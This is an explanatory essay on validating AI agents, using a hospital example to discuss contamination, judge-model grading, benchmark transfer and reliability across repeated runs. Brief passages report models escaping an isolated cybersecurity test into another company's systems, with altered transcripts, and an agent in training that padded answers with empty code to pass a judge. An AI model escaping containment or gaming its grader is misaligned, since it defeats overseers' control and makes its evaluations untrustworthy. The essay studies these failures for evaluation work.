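So far the population has been independent of the system. Now suppose hospital B lets its agent book the missing tests as well as list them. Each booking changes the record, which changes what the agent finds at the next step.

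This limits the use of old data. A researcher can run EHMRG on patients from 2015 because the score's output has no effect on its inputs. But the 2015 records contain no response to an action that nobody took. If an agent tries to book a scan on a day when the scanner was free, the records don't show whether the booking would have gone through or which other patient would have lost the slot. To find out, B needs a working copy of its booking system or a live test. For tests on past records, agents that change things therefore differ in kind from risk scores, while an agent that only reads can run on stored records much as a risk score does.

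An agent can also change how people behave. In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) advise designers to ask in advance whether an agent's activity will shift the data around it, bias its own data or alter people's behaviour. At hospital B, doctors who know that an agent checks for missed tests may become less careful about booking tests. Staff may also keep the easy cases and give the agent the hard ones. If the agent gets 95% of easy records and 70% of hard ones right, a test on a mix of 70% easy and 30% hard records gives a V of 87.5%. If staff then send it 40% easy and 60% hard records, V falls to 80%, even though the agent's accuracy on each kind of record has not changed.

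The population depends on the system in use, so it can be written as P<sub>s</sub>. A test before launch estimates V(s, P, m) for the old population, whereas the hospital gets V(s, P<sub>s</sub>, m). The second quantity is just as well defined, but the hospital can measure it only after the agent has been in use for a while. Predictive models have the same problem, though it is probably worse for agents, because people can change what they ask for as well as what they do with the answer.

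### Whether the test data are really external

External data also have to be independent of the model's development. This is easy to check for EHMRG because the developers said which hospitals and years they used. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that independence lets us use a model's error on a test set to draw a conclusion about its expected error on the same problem. Some kinds of dependence do no harm, but it is a problem if the model has already seen the answers.

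Foundation models train on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them from the web. Hekler and Buettner point out that this training data may include the exam questions and guidelines that researchers later use as tests. If the vendor does not disclose the data, nobody outside the company can confirm that a test was new to the model.

The obvious answer is to keep the test private. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this closes only one of five routes by which a model can get at the answers:

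1. The test items were in the training data. Keeping the items private prevents this.
2. The sources behind the items were in the training data. A private genetics test built from published case reports has this problem from the start.
3. Training continued after the answer became known, so that a question meant to test prediction tests memory.
4. The items are new but follow a familiar pattern, and the model may fail once someone changes the names or numbers.
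5. The agent finds the answer during the run, in a file or on the web.

Hospital B's records have never been public, so the first route is probably closed, but the last is still open. Suppose B tests the agent on last year's patients, and one record contains a letter from March apologising for a scan that nobody booked in January. An agent that reads the letter will list the scan even if it noticed nothing in the January notes. B has to cut off each record at the date when the agent would have read it, just as the sepsis researchers had to discard scores recorded after doctors had acted.

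This last kind of contamination happens during a particular run, so test designers cannot rule it out in advance. The evaluator has to read the logs, and even that may not be enough. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the models reached the test answers, and that the transcripts had been altered. Because this is a single case, and the operator had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, it shows that isolation can fail but not how often.

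Few evaluators report enough for a reader to judge any of this. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 41 documents, about half from organisations releasing models and half research papers. None of the documents addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed about when an item on the form applied, so the more detailed percentages deserve little weight.

Could outsiders detect contamination from a model's behaviour? Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, cite an earlier study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits gave the right answer. They add that a finding of "no evidence" can mean either that the test was clean or that the audit was too weak. For an audit with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they give an approximate limit:

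smallest detectable share of seen items ≈ 2.49 ÷ (e × √n)

Here n is the number of items, and e is the distance between the detector's scores for seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. With 400 items and an e of 0.5, the limit is about 25%, so a model that had seen a fifth of the test would still have a good chance of passing the audit. The formula is rough, and the sample sizes that Shihab and colleagues calculated from it were wrong in all nine cases that they could check properly. Estimating e also requires items that the model is known to have seen and comparable items that it has not seen, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model.

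Having a neutral host run the tests is a partial remedy. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a programme in which data owners submit unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and the agency runs the tests in a closed environment. It began with three tests and results from one model. This arrangement keeps test items out of training data, but it does not help when the items are drawn from public sources. The programme also tests models alone, whereas hospital B needs to test a model with its own prompt and tools.

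Independence can still be defined for an agent, and a vendor could open its training data to an auditor to check it. Until a vendor does, an outsider has to take the independence of many tests partly on trust, unlike a user of EHMRG.

### Three positions on the move from hospital A to hospital B

Benthall and Clark question whether a large model's general performance, however good, could even in principle validate a particular organisation's agent. They give three reasons, all about missing information, and each applies to hospital B. The foundation model's training data did not include B's private abbreviations and habits. The supplier that builds the agent may not know how the vendor will change the model or what B's clinicians count as a missed test. And the vendor's general assurances cannot give B's managers the confidence they need. Even models much better than those of 2025 have no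 information about B's conventions until someone puts it in the prompt or the tools.

Benthall and Clark's argument seems right, but its scope is limited to the step from general performance to a particular use. They don't rule out validating an agent, but they want its users to do it, for the application as a whole. They also suggest that a hospital able to specify the task precisely enough might find that a smaller, simpler model would do. Hospital A's 92% is closer evidence than general performance, because it comes from the same task in another hospital.

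General evidence may also be worth more than they allow. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) uses a method from educational testing, the Rasch model, which separates a test-taker's ability θ from a question's difficulty d:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − d)</sup>)

An agent with an ability of 2 gets 88% of records right if their difficulty is 0, and 73% if it is 1. If hospital B's records are harder than hospital A's, the agent's raw score at A would overstate its score at B, but the ability estimate could still predict the score at B. On benchmark questions, ability estimates carried over to new sets much better than average scores did. The method works only if each record's difficulty is the same for every system and someone has already measured it. Hospital B should worry about cases such as an abbreviation that confuses only this agent,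 because they would make the prediction wrong.

Payzun and colleagues hold the second position, that validation makes sense once an institution has fixed the whole application and its use. They would examine the data, design, performance, governance and computing infrastructure, and retest whenever someone changes the foundation model, prompt template, search component or tool descriptions. Their paper draws on experience validating such systems for financial institutions and reports no measurements of its own. But there is evidence elsewhere that testing the parts is not enough. Reynolds describes legal research products that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented content) because they searched a trusted database. An independent evaluation found that two of them hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

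On this view, hospital B should freeze its configuration, draw perhaps 200 records from its own wards and compare the agent's lists with those its clinicians have prepared. V(s<sub>B</sub>, P<sub>B</sub>, m) is then a definite quantity that B can estimate. With a sample of this size, one more defect can change the result, as Reynolds's invented figures for the law firm show. The firm tolerates defects in at most 3% of memos. If one memo in 200 is defective, the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.35% and the agent passes, but if two are defective, the bound is 3.11% and the result is inconclusive. A pass would apply only to the frozen version and the kinds of request that the firm sampled.

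Hospital B's decision now rests on its own test, and hospital A's 92% plays no part in the argument. Reynolds calls this replacement, because local evidence takes the place of the wider claim without confirming it. A's result can still help B choose which agents to try. To learn whether scores at A predict scores at B, the hospitals would have to test several different agents at both. So the second position keeps validation possible, but mostly in its local form.

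The third position is that predictive models were always in this situation. It follows from the view of Van Calster and colleagues, who were writing about predictive models, that an external validation is evidence about one setting at one time. Raji and colleagues' complaint about general benchmarks also supports it, since they were criticizing tests with fixed labels. Hekler and Buettner describe how narrow an intended use European regulation can require even for a skin cancer detector: dermatology residents, one type of phone camera, German university hospitals, and patients referred by a general practitioner. If hospital B were importing a risk score, it would still have to test the score locally and perhaps retrain the model, as health systems did with Epic's second sepsis model.

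This is correct as a point about definitions, since V has the same form for a score and for an agent, and neither ever had a value of V that held everywhere. But in practice hospital B loses more than this implies. Suppose the agent's accuracy at B falls from 88% to 80% over a year. The cause may be a change in the patients, in how doctors write their notes, in what staff ask for, or in the model itself. With EHMRG, B could rule out a change in the score by running the same formula on both years' patients. It can make the same check on the agent only if the vendor still offers last year's model.

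## Benchmark studies: scoring open-ended work and forecasting results on new tasks

Hospital B's plan to test its agent on 200 of its own records works only if someone can score each run and the scores indicate how the agent will perform on records it hasn't seen. The formula for V assumes both. Most of the evidence on these assumptions comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare models, so the results bear only indirectly on a hospital's decision, but they cover far more systems and scoring methods than a hospital could try.

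### Four ways to score a run

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each with its own mark. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition for agents that help to maintain industrial equipment. The organisers' rubric covered task completion, retrieval accuracy, result verification, action sequencing, clarity and avoidance of hallucination. Separate marks make it easier to see why a run did badly, but the criteria can overlap. Across the competition's 22 tasks, the rate of hallucination correlated with overall quality at about −0.93. Patel and colleagues interpret hallucination as an early sign of wider failure. Alternatively, the six marks may not have been separate measurements, since a single grader gave all of them.

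A rubric also misses any fault its writers did not anticipate. If hospital B's rubric covers completeness and clarity but leaves out urgency, a list that puts an overdue cancer scan below a routine blood test could get full marks.

In an expert panel, two or more specialists mark the same work independently and then discuss their disagreements. This is slow and expensive, and the disagreements can be large. For *PHMForge*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 99 test tasks about predicting and diagnosing faults in engines, bearings, batteries and other equipment. Pairs of specialists rated the quality of 30 of them on four-point scales. On seven of the 30, the two specialists differed by at least two points on some aspect of quality. After discussion, the team revised six of the seven and replaced the other.

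A judge model receives the request, the agent's output and usually a rubric or a reference answer, and returns a mark. It can grade thousands of runs cheaply, but its marks may depend on something other than quality, such as length. The competition used a judge model, and Patel and colleagues found that successful runs tended to be shorter than failed ones, so the judge does not seem to have rewarded length. The organisers had not tested whether an agent could manipulate the judge through the text of its output.

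Finally, a program can compare the data as the agent leaves it with the result the task called for. If hospital B lets its agent book scans, a final-state check would look in the booking system for the right scan and the right patient, and ignore the agent's closing summary. Such a check doesn't measure how well a letter is written, and it misses mistakes that the agent made and then undid. An agent that books a scan for the wrong patient, cancels it a minute later and then books the correct one leaves the same bookings as an agent that made no mistake, although the wrong patient may already have received a text message.

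### Judge models compared with experts

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a position paper, collect evidence on how well these methods work. They report that a judge model reached an agreement of 0.61 on a set of tasks where human experts reached 0.74 to 0.82. The figures come from PHMForge, and the measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

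Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Larger gaps between marks lower alpha more. For example, if the squared gap between two raters' marks averages 0.5, and would average 2 if marks were paired at random, alpha is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Li and colleagues treat values above 0.7 as substantial agreement.

They gave Claude Sonnet 4.0, a model from 2025, the same 30 tasks and the same written scales as the specialists:

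| What the raters judged | Agreement between two specialists | Agreement between the judge model and the specialists' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Realism of the task | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Suitable difficulty | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Correctness of the stored answer | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Overall | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The fair comparison is therefore between 0.61 and 0.78, and the judge did worse in every row. It rated the tasks as more realistic and less difficult than the specialists did.

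However, the specialists and the judge model in this experiment rated the test tasks themselves, not an agent's work. In their position paper, Patel and colleagues use the result as evidence against using judge models to grade agents. It is weak evidence for that, because grading a run against a reference answer may well be easier than deciding whether a maintenance request sounds realistic. The judge came closest to the specialists on the correctness of stored answers, the criterion most like grading, though with 30 tasks and one model that comparison is rough.

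### Checking each change that the agent makes

Better evidence on grading comes from Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, who tested two graders on agents' actual work. In their benchmark, an agent operates a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. One request is to make every contact aged 24 or younger a year older. For each request, a human annotator wrote down the shortest series of changes that would fulfil it. A program called the verifier then compares the agent's changes with that series:

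1. The agent must have used the same tools the same number of times.
2. Fixed values, such as the identity of the email it is answering, must match exactly. A judge model compares free text, such as the body of the email.
3. Changes that depend on one another must come in the right order, while independent changes can come in any order.
4. If a request specifies a delay, the action may come at most five seconds early or 25 seconds late.

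Froger and colleagues labelled 450 runs by hand as successes or failures. They report precision, the share of runs the grader passed that were successes, and recall, the share of successes that the grader passed. For a hospital alarm, these measures are called positive predictive value and sensitivity. The verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.53 and 0.83 for a judge model that received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. Both graders used the same language model, so the improvement came from splitting the job into small checks, most of which need no judgement.

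The published figures imply that about a third of the 450 runs were real successes, and that the judge on its own passed about a third of the failures. As with sepsis alarms, its precision would fall if successes were rarer. On a harder set of tasks where 10% of runs succeed, a judge with the same error rates would be right about only about 22% of the runs it passed.

The Gaia2 verifier uses a language-model judge to compare free text, although the position paper describes the verifier as needing no evaluation by a language model. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier to reward an agent during training, the agent learned to fill its answers with complicated code that had no useful content, and the judge passed them. An extra check on writing style stopped this. The 450 runs can't show how well the verifier would detect other tricks an agent might learn when trained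 against it.

The verifier can also be too strict, because it accepts only one set of changes. An agent that sends the right message through the Messages app fails if the annotator used the Chats app. A verifier like this at hospital B would fail an agent that booked a free slot on Tuesday if the clinicians had written down Wednesday. The verifier also doesn't check what the agent only reads. That is reasonable on a simulated phone, where reading does no harm, but a hospital would want to fail an agent that opened records without permission.

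### Whether "sepsis" is any less artificial

The use of a rubric is not a good reason to reject a test of an agent, because people also construct the labels for predictive models. Sepsis has several competing definitions, and radiologists often disagree about whether the same X-ray shows pneumonia. If experts can settle on a definition of sepsis, they can also define an acceptable follow-up letter.

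In a silent test, a rule applied to the patient's record gives the same sepsis label whichever model a researcher is testing. A judge model, however, reads the agent's output before producing its label, so the output can influence the label, as it did in Gaia2. A hospital can limit this problem by keeping one version of the judge, having clinicians mark a sample of runs without seeing the judge's marks, and reporting the judge's precision and recall on that sample.

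A label can be reliable but measure the wrong thing. For example, two clinicians might agree perfectly on whether a letter is polite when the hospital needs to know whether patients understand what to do next. Such a label has low construct validity, which is the extent to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure.

PHMForge's score depends partly on a step that would be impossible in real use. In its tasks on remaining useful life (how long a part will last before it fails), the agent has to load the true values and compare its predictions with them. Li and colleagues count a run as incomplete if the agent skips this step, even if its predictions are accurate. They want to encourage good practice, but an engineer with a working engine has no true values to load, because the engine has not failed yet.

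Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for such problems across the field. Their 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences, almost all of them recent. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 12.3% took all their items from easily available data, and another 27.0% took some. Only 16.0% reported statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

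Convenient data can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will handle harder arithmetic. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing an agent on the tidy records it keeps for training new staff.

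The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two reviewers labelled the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that benchmark designers often do not examine how a benchmark's score relates to its purpose.

Several of the review's eight recommendations would help hospital B. One is to separate the skill of interest from incidental ones. If the agent finds every missed test but the scoring program rejects its date format, the score mostly reflects date formatting. Another is to study the failures and their causes, which would reveal the date problem. Bean and colleagues also advise sampling tasks at random or by type from a defined range, which for B is its own discharged patients.

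### How to compare two rankings

Predictive validity is how well results on one set of tasks forecast results on tasks not yet seen. Researchers often measure it with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of systems on the two sets. Suppose five agents take a public test and then a hidden one:

| Agent | Public score | Public rank | Hidden score | Hidden rank | Difference in rank, squared |
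|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 52% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 74% | 2 | 58% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 70% | 3 | 49% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 61% | 4 | 33% | 5 | 1 |
| E | 55% | 5 | 40% | 4 | 1 |

If no agents tie, the formula for n agents, with d as the difference in rank, is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Here the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

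Every agent did worse on the hidden test despite the correlation of 0.8, and the average score fell from 68% to 46%. A hospital that required at least 60% would have accepted four of the five agents based on their public scores and none based on their hidden scores. Spearman's correlation doesn't reflect the fall in scores because it uses only ranks. When there are few agents, a change in one agent's rank can also alter the correlation greatly. If A had dropped from first to last and the other four had kept their order, ρ would have been 0.

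### The 149-team competition

The industrial-maintenance competition is a real example of such a comparison, with two tracks. In the planning track, entrants rewrote the instructions and code that turn a request into a plan, while the software that carries out the plan stayed fixed. In the execution track, entrants changed that software while the plan stayed fixed. Every entry ran on the foundation model Llama 3 70B, so the competition compared differently configured systems built on the same model.

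Although 149 teams registered, many never submitted a working entry, and the comparison covers 20 planning entries and 13 execution entries. Each entry faced 11 public tasks during development and then 11 hidden ones about kinds of equipment that were new to it. Patel and colleagues report these results:

| Track | Entries | Average public score | Average hidden score | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
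| Planning | 20 | 54.0% | 42.7% | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.5% | 53.2% | −0.13 |

In the planning track, the teams' ranking held up fairly well, but scores fell by 11.3 points on average. In the execution track, the average score barely changed, but the ranking changed almost completely. The team with the top public score fell from 73% to 45%, and two other teams rose from 45% to 64%.

The organisers' final ranking gave public results twice the weight of hidden ones, which allowed a system that scored only 45% on the hidden tasks in both tracks to win overall. The formula also gave a nominal weight of 10% to a measure of similarity in meaning, but this measure had almost no effect because the organisers had left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place. The official winner came first in only 44% of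 the 80 combinations of weights and scales that Patel and colleagues tried.

A hospital can draw only limited conclusions from these correlations, because scores on 11 tasks are imprecise. Each task is worth 9.1 points, so the average fall in planning is little more than one task. If an agent's true success rate is 55%, its score on 11 tasks has a standard error of about 15 points, which is enough to change many teams' rankings. The organisers also chose each team's best public result from as many as 50 attempts. The best of many attempts usually benefits from luck, so scores would probably have fallen somewhat even if the hidden tasks had concerned the same equipment.

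In the position paper, Patel and colleagues give an approximate 95% interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution correlation and call the result only suggestive. The analysis of the competition is less careful. It concludes that public execution scores give no information about hidden performance, but thirteen entries are too few to establish that. The planning result is firmer, though its interval is still wide, at roughly 0.35 to 0.87 by the usual approximation.

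### From one benchmark to another

Moving to a different benchmark is a bigger change than moving to new tasks in the same competition. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis by Bandel and colleagues (2026) that compared agents on six quite different benchmarks and found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.85 means that the better of two agents on one benchmark also does better on the other about 83% of the time. At 0.32 this falls to about 61%, not much better than chance. So a good ranking on one benchmark may not be useful elsewhere, and a hospital usually won't know in advance whether it will be.

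Even when ranks do carry over, scores may not. Gaia2 has one group of tasks that require a long series of changes and another that require acting at the right time. Froger and colleagues' results for four 2025 configurations show how far apart the two groups were:

| Configuration | Long series of changes | Acting on time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
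| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8% | 1.2% |

Only the two GPT-5 configurations swap ranks, which gives a ρ of 0.8. Someone who chose Claude 4 Sonnet based on its first score would have picked the best of the four for time-critical work, but it would still have failed more than 90% of the time.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found the same pattern more widely, when it used a selection of tasks to predict results on eight agent benchmarks. Predictions of rank stayed fairly accurate under stricter tests, but predictions of scores got much worse. The paper concludes that ranking agents is easier to defend than estimating their absolute ability. Hospital B could use such rankings to choose which two or three agents to try, but it needs the absolute error rate to decide whether to let one work on patients' records.

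PHMForge shows that an agent's performance can drop sharply even within one field. One agent completed 84.1% of tasks on familiar equipment but 42.7% when it had to move from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors. The benchmark contains only five motor tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Ranking agents by predictive validity

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues propose to change what leaderboards reward. At present, most rank agents by average score on the benchmark's own tasks. Patel and colleagues would also reward agents whose position holds up on other tasks, and they describe three tests of increasing difficulty:

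- Held-out tasks: split one benchmark at random, keeping the mix of task types the same, and check whether the ranking on one part holds on the rest. Passing this test means little, but failing it is a bad sign.
- Transfer between subsets: rank agents on all types of task except one, then test them on the type left out. A ranking based on chillers, for instance, might or might not hold for hydraulic pumps.
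- Altered requests: reword a request, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details. An agent that had really solved the original should do equally well.

Shifting the dates fits poorly in the third group. A question about last week has a different answer from one about the week before, so the evaluator needs a new reference answer, even though Patel and colleagues describe the altered requests as equivalent in meaning.

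They combine the results into one score for each configured system c:

PV(c) = α × mean − β × σ − γ × IQR

The mean is the system's average score on the original tasks. The standard deviation σ measures how much the system's rank varies across the three tests, and IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores on individual tasks. Patel and colleagues have not yet fitted the weights α, β and γ to any data.

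The weights can determine which agent wins. Suppose agent X averages 78 points and ranks 1st, 6th and 9th on the three tests, while agent Y averages 72 and ranks 3rd, 3rd and 4th. Then σ is 3.3 for X and 0.5 for Y. If α is 1 and both agents have the same IQR, X narrowly beats Y when β is 2 but loses when β is 3.

The formula has other problems. It subtracts ranks from percentages, so a badly chosen weight could make one term irrelevant, as happened in the competition. If tasks are scored pass or fail, the IQR is 0 for an agent that passes either 80% or 20% of them, but 1 for an agent that passes half. Patel and colleagues also plan to choose the weights that best match rankings on the second and third tests. Those tests could then not provide independent evidence that the formula works, so checking it would require another set of tasks.

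To their credit, they state in advance what results would count against them. They will regard their position as refuted if a controlled study fails to show the following:

1. The rank correlation between original and new tasks is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.
2. In at least 10% of splits, an agent from the original top three drops out of the top five on new tasks.
3. Average score and instability on new tasks have a correlation above 0.2, so that high-scoring agents tend to be less stable.
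4. The top ten by the new formula and the top ten by average score have an overlap below 0.85, where overlap is the number of agents in both lists divided by the number in either.

The fourth condition is easy to meet. If the two lists differ by a single agent, they share nine of the eleven agents that appear on either list, an overlap of 0.82. The first condition is also easy to meet with a small benchmark, because chance lowers the correlation even when the new tasks are of the same kind. A fairer study would compare the correlation on new types of task with that on held-out tasks of the old type, and attribute only the difference to the change in task type.

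All of this is a plan for research, and the position paper contains no new controlled experiment. Its evidence comes from one field, industrial maintenance, and it draws heavily on fourteen unpublished studies, several of them student projects at Columbia University. Its lead author, Dhaval Patel of IBM, also led the analysis of the competition and co-wrote PHMForge, so these sources are not independent of one another. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data connecting any benchmark ranking with results in actual use, such as how often operators overrule an agent. An agent could also rank first on all three tests and still make too many mistakes for a hospital to use it.

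### Forecasting from the demands of a task

A hospital with one agent and a new batch of records wants to know how often that agent will succeed, regardless of how it ranks against others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to forecast success on each task from what the task requires. Unlike the Rasch model, their method estimates difficulty from the question itself, so it can forecast success on a question that no system has answered.

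The researchers wrote 18 scales for rating what a task demands, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how much material it contains. In one puzzle that psychologists use, someone moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where she will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and added a nineteenth rating for how hard the answer is to guess.

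Next, the team ran 15 language models on all the questions. For each model they trained a forecaster, a standard statistical method that uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer it correctly. In a simplified version with four abilities, a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand (4) exceeds the model's second ability (2). The forecast therefore comes with a reason for the expected result, which an average score does not provide.

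They measured the forecasts with the c-statistic, this time comparing questions that the model got right with questions that it got wrong. The averages below give more weight to stronger models:

| Questions in the test | c-statistic | Average gap between forecast and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
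| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

A language model that the team trained to make forecasts from each question's text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks. Its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and it did much worse on new benchmarks, so the ratings seem to capture something more general than the wording.

Forecasts like these have an advantage over rank correlations because their average estimates V. If the forecasts for hospital B's next 200 records averaged 0.86, the hospital could expect the agent to get about 172 right. The hospital could also send the records with the lowest forecasts to a nurse. However, the gap of four percentage points is an average over many benchmarks, so the error on a particular hospital's records could be larger.

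The error may well be larger for an agent. Zhou and colleagues tested language models on their own, mostly answering questions, and say that few of their benchmarks involved interaction or adapting to new information. On new benchmarks, the c-statistic fell most for reasoning models, which are the closest to the models in current agents. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their set of questions, especially a shortage of very hard ones, and expect better coverage to help, but they have not shown this. The scales also describe only the request, not the agent's surroundings, so a rating of one of B's records would not reflect a search tool that misses scanned letters.

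Hospital B could check the method with little extra work when it runs its own test. It would need a forecaster trained on earlier results from the same configured system. The hospital would rate its 200 records, write down the forecasts before the agent starts, and compare them with the clinicians' marks afterwards.

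## Controlled experiments: repeated runs, changed wording and long tasks

Suppose hospital B tests its agent once on each of 200 records and the agent gets 160 right, an accuracy of 80%. If the hospital ran the same records again, EHMRG would return the same 200 risks, but the agent might fail on the same 40 records or on 40 different ones. Researchers can find out which by repeating runs under fixed conditions. They can then change one thing at a time, such as the wording of a request, to see its effect.

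### Two agents with the same accuracy

Imagine two agents that each succeed in 80% of runs. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 80% of records and always fails on the rest. The erratic agent has an independent 80% chance on every record, every time. If the hospital runs each record four times, the erratic agent passes all four runs on only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41 of the records:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
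|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Records passed four times out of four | 80% | 41% |
| Records passed at least once in four | 80% | 99.8% |

Only repeated runs can separate the two agents, because both would keep scoring about 80% if more records were tested once each. Repetition also makes the accuracy figure more precise for the erratic agent, but not for the steady one, whose extra runs add no information. With one run on each of 200 records, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points for both agents. With five runs on each record, it falls to 1.3 points for the erratic agent and stays at 2.8 for the steady one.

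Either agent could be the better choice for the hospital. Staff may be able to find a pattern in the steady agent's failures, such as scanned letters, and give those records to a nurse. The erratic agent could fail on any record, but the hospital could run it three times on each one and keep the majority answer, which would be right about 90% of the time. This works if the agent only reads records, but an agent that books scans would make three sets of bookings.

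### An experiment on fifteen models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how real agents behave in repeated runs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from older ones such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An earlier preprint covered 14.

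The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent provides customer service to simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of these 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the randomness in the choice of words to zero where the model allowed it. Results can still vary at that setting, because small rounding differences on a vendor's servers can change the output. The team then varied the conditions:

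- GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce.
- A program made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, for example by simulating a timeout.
- Another program changed the format of the data, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the logs and looked for broken rules and harmful errors. From all this the team calculated twelve metrics:

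| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, format changes and reworded requests |
| Predictability | The calibration of the agent's stated confidence, its discrimination, and a combined measure called the Brier score |
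| Safety | The share of tasks with no broken rule, and the severity of the harm when the agent breaks one |

A robustness score is a ratio of accuracies, so an agent that gets 80% of the original requests right and 60% of the reworded ones scores 0.75. The predictability metrics apply the same ideas as an external validation of EHMRG, except that the agent is predicting its own success. Discrimination is again the c-statistic, here comparing the agent's confidence on tasks it got right with its confidence on tasks it got wrong. The Brier score here is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result.

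Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Their safety score can hide one too, since it multiplies how often the agent breaks rules by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a minor breach (weight 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a grave one (weight 1) in 1% of tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, describes such uneven severity as common in agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic.

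### A formula that needed correcting

Outcome consistency is the metric that separates the steady agent from the erratic one. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, the task scores:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

The preprint used a different formula, which divided the variance of a task's results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, p. For pass-or-fail results, both quantities equal p(1 − p), so every task with mixed results got the same value. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same consistency score as one that succeeded three times. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the mistake in the later version and thank four readers for spotting it.

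The corrected formula also has quirks. An agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. Estimating the score from five runs makes agents look more consistent than they are: the erratic agent's true score is 0.36, but its five-run estimates would average 0.49, and those of an agent whose every result was a coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0. The score also depends on accuracy, although the researchers wanted it not to. An agent with 90% accuracy cannot score below 0.64, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score almost anything.

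### Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months of model releases. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the 14-model version, gives a range of 30% to 75%, which may not match the results of the corrected formula.

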